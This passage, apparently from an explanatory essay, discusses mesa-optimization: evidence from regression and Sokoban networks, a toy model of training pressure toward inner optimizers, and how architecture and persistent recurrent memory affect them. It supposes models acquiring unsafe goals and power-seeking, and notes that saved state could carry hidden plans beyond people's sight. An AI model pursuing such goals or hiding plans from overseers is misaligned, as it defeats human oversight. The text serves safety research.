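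Alignment researchers disagreed about the importance of the gradient descent results when they first came out. Some saw them as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers occur in practice. Others thought this missed what makes optimizers dangerous. For example, seeking power is useful to a system that evaluates its outputs by their effects on the world, but not to one that only fits a curve. One reply is that the 2019 definition doesn't require an optimizer to evaluate its outputs this way. The gradient descent that trains ordinary networks doesn't seek power either, and researchers still call it an optimizer.

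Much of this dispute is about terminology, and the two sides could accept the same conclusion about the evidence. These results make it much harder for a sceptic to dismiss mesa-optimization by claiming that an inner optimization algorithm is too inefficient, or too odd a structure, for training to find. A sceptic can still hold that training favours inner optimizers that fit data over ones that have goals about the world, because the regression results don't bear on that question.

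The Sokoban network is relevant to mesa-optimization because its inner process selects moves that lead to a desired arrangement of boxes. But its world is a playable area of 64 squares, and its training rewarded exactly that arrangement. The only known mismatch is that the inner process ignores the training penalty for each move, which is harmless. The network shows that training can produce an inner planner, but not that a model trained on varied tasks would acquire a dangerous goal. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal.

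In *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, Blaine raises another difficulty with applying the regression results to language models by asking how GPT would determine the loss from a prompt in ordinary language. The regression networks learn a single loss during training and use it for every prompt. If a language model instead has to infer from the prompt what would count as a good answer, a layer with one fixed loss can't explain how it does that. Blaine also asks whether any such optimization would come from next-word prediction or from later training on human feedback. This would matter for safety because the later training rewards a model for effects on people as well as for predicting text.

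Hubinger and colleagues are ultimately worried about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a search process is enough to expect a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Their definition is therefore less useful as a test of safety, because an architecture that cannot contain an inner search could still be unsafe.

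### Why another architecture would still favour inner optimization

Hubinger and colleagues attribute much of the pressure towards inner optimization to the task. Suppose that an environment has $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power, where each bit halves the remaining options. It can spend them on tuning the model's behaviour in every situation, or on finding an algorithm that performs $x$ bits of optimization itself each time the model runs. Finding that algorithm costs $f(x)$ bits. Their model assumes that training settles on the amount

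$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The tuning must be divided among all $N$ situations, while the inner algorithm can apply its full power to whichever one comes up.

Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. With 10 situations, the best $x$ is 5, and tuning provides nearly all of the roughly 1,000 bits that each situation gets. With 100 situations, the inner algorithm provides 50 bits and tuning provides 75. With 1,000 situations, the best choice uses the whole budget on the inner algorithm, which then provides 100 bits.

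The architecture affects $f(x)$, the amount of optimization needed to find the inner algorithm, as well as how much computation the model can do when it runs. If replacing attention quadrupled $f(x)$, then with 100 situations, $x$ would fall from 50 to 12.5. With 1,000 situations, $x$ would fall from 100 to 50, but training would still devote all its optimization to finding the inner algorithm. A less suitable architecture would therefore weaken the inner optimizer, but having one would still be an advantage.

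Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and nobody can measure its quantities in a real network. Its main prediction agrees with the regression experiments, though, in which the gradient step emerged only when the training tasks varied. The model also suggests that the best way to discourage inner optimization might be to train on narrow tasks, whereas developers of language models train on varied ones.

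Two other pressures in their account do not depend on attention. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short procedure for solving any maze can be simpler than a long list of turns for one complicated maze. Predicting people may also require a model to represent how people pursue goals, and the model could then reuse that machinery for itself. A Mamba model trained on human text would be under the same pressure as a transformer.

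The best defense of the architectural argument is that training may never reach an inner optimizer, even if one would improve the model's score. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so the intermediate steps must also improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm may need to be in place before it brings any benefit. Small design changes can also matter, as when widening GRIL's window by one token stopped it from learning the gradient step. Some architecture might therefore make inner planning very hard for training to find. Showing this would require training it on tasks that reward planning and examining the results, as researchers did with DRC. Blaine remarks that nobody would expect optimization from looking at GPT's architecture, and DRC's convolutional LSTM doesn't look much like a planner either.

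### What a change of architecture could alter

The choice of architecture could matter most for memory, where transformers may have the advantage. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour mesa-optimization, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. DRC, the Sokoban network, seems to use this extra time when it walks in circles. A transformer has to compute each prediction in a fixed number of layers, unless it writes out intermediate steps, which people can at least try to read. Mamba is a less clear case than DRC because its state update is linear, so most of its nonlinear computation still has to happen from one layer to the next.

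The 2019 paper describes a hypothetical, more extreme case in which a network keeps its state across episodes, although Duan and colleagues' network already did this within a single task. With a recurrent language model, a developer could save the state at the end of one conversation and load it at the start of another. Anything an inner process had learned, and any unfinished plan, would then carry over without appearing in any text. A developer could also save a transformer's keys and values, but these take up more space with every token. Persistent memory therefore takes less space in a recurrent model, which could make it harder for people to keep track of what the model has learned since training.

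A fixed-size state also limits how much of its input a model can remember. A recurrent model that can't look up one entry in a long phone book would struggle with a plan that depends on many such details. This limit would restrict both harmful and useful plans, and hybrids avoid it by keeping some attention layers. The limit also wouldn't prevent a model from having a bad goal. The agent that goes to red things doesn't need to remember earlier inputs to prefer red, because training has stored that preference in its weights.

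Designers could also build in the optimization. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that this might reduce the benefit of learning an inner optimizer, particularly if the model supplied only the objective and a fixed algorithm optimized it. MesaNet comes close to this, since its solver is fixed and training determines the regression problem. However, the built-in optimization has to be relevant to the task. A least-squares solver could replace a learned method for fitting linear models, but it wouldn't find a route around a wall, so a learned planner elsewhere in the network could still be useful.

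Which architecture would be easier to inspect is less clear. Attention weights indicate which earlier tokens a layer drew on, whereas a recurrent state mixes them together. Yet the Sokoban planner, which researchers understand in unusual detail, is recurrent. Taufeeque and colleagues examined all 96 channels by hand and labeled all but 21. By editing the channels that pass on the next move, they changed the agent's action as intended in 99.7% of cases. They also improved the planner by multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, after which it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board despite having trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

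The convolutional design made the network's plan much easier to read, because it ties each memory unit to a square of the board, and a plan in Sokoban is a path across those squares. A language model has no board, whether it uses attention or a recurrent state, so researchers would have to discover how it represents a plan before they could read one.
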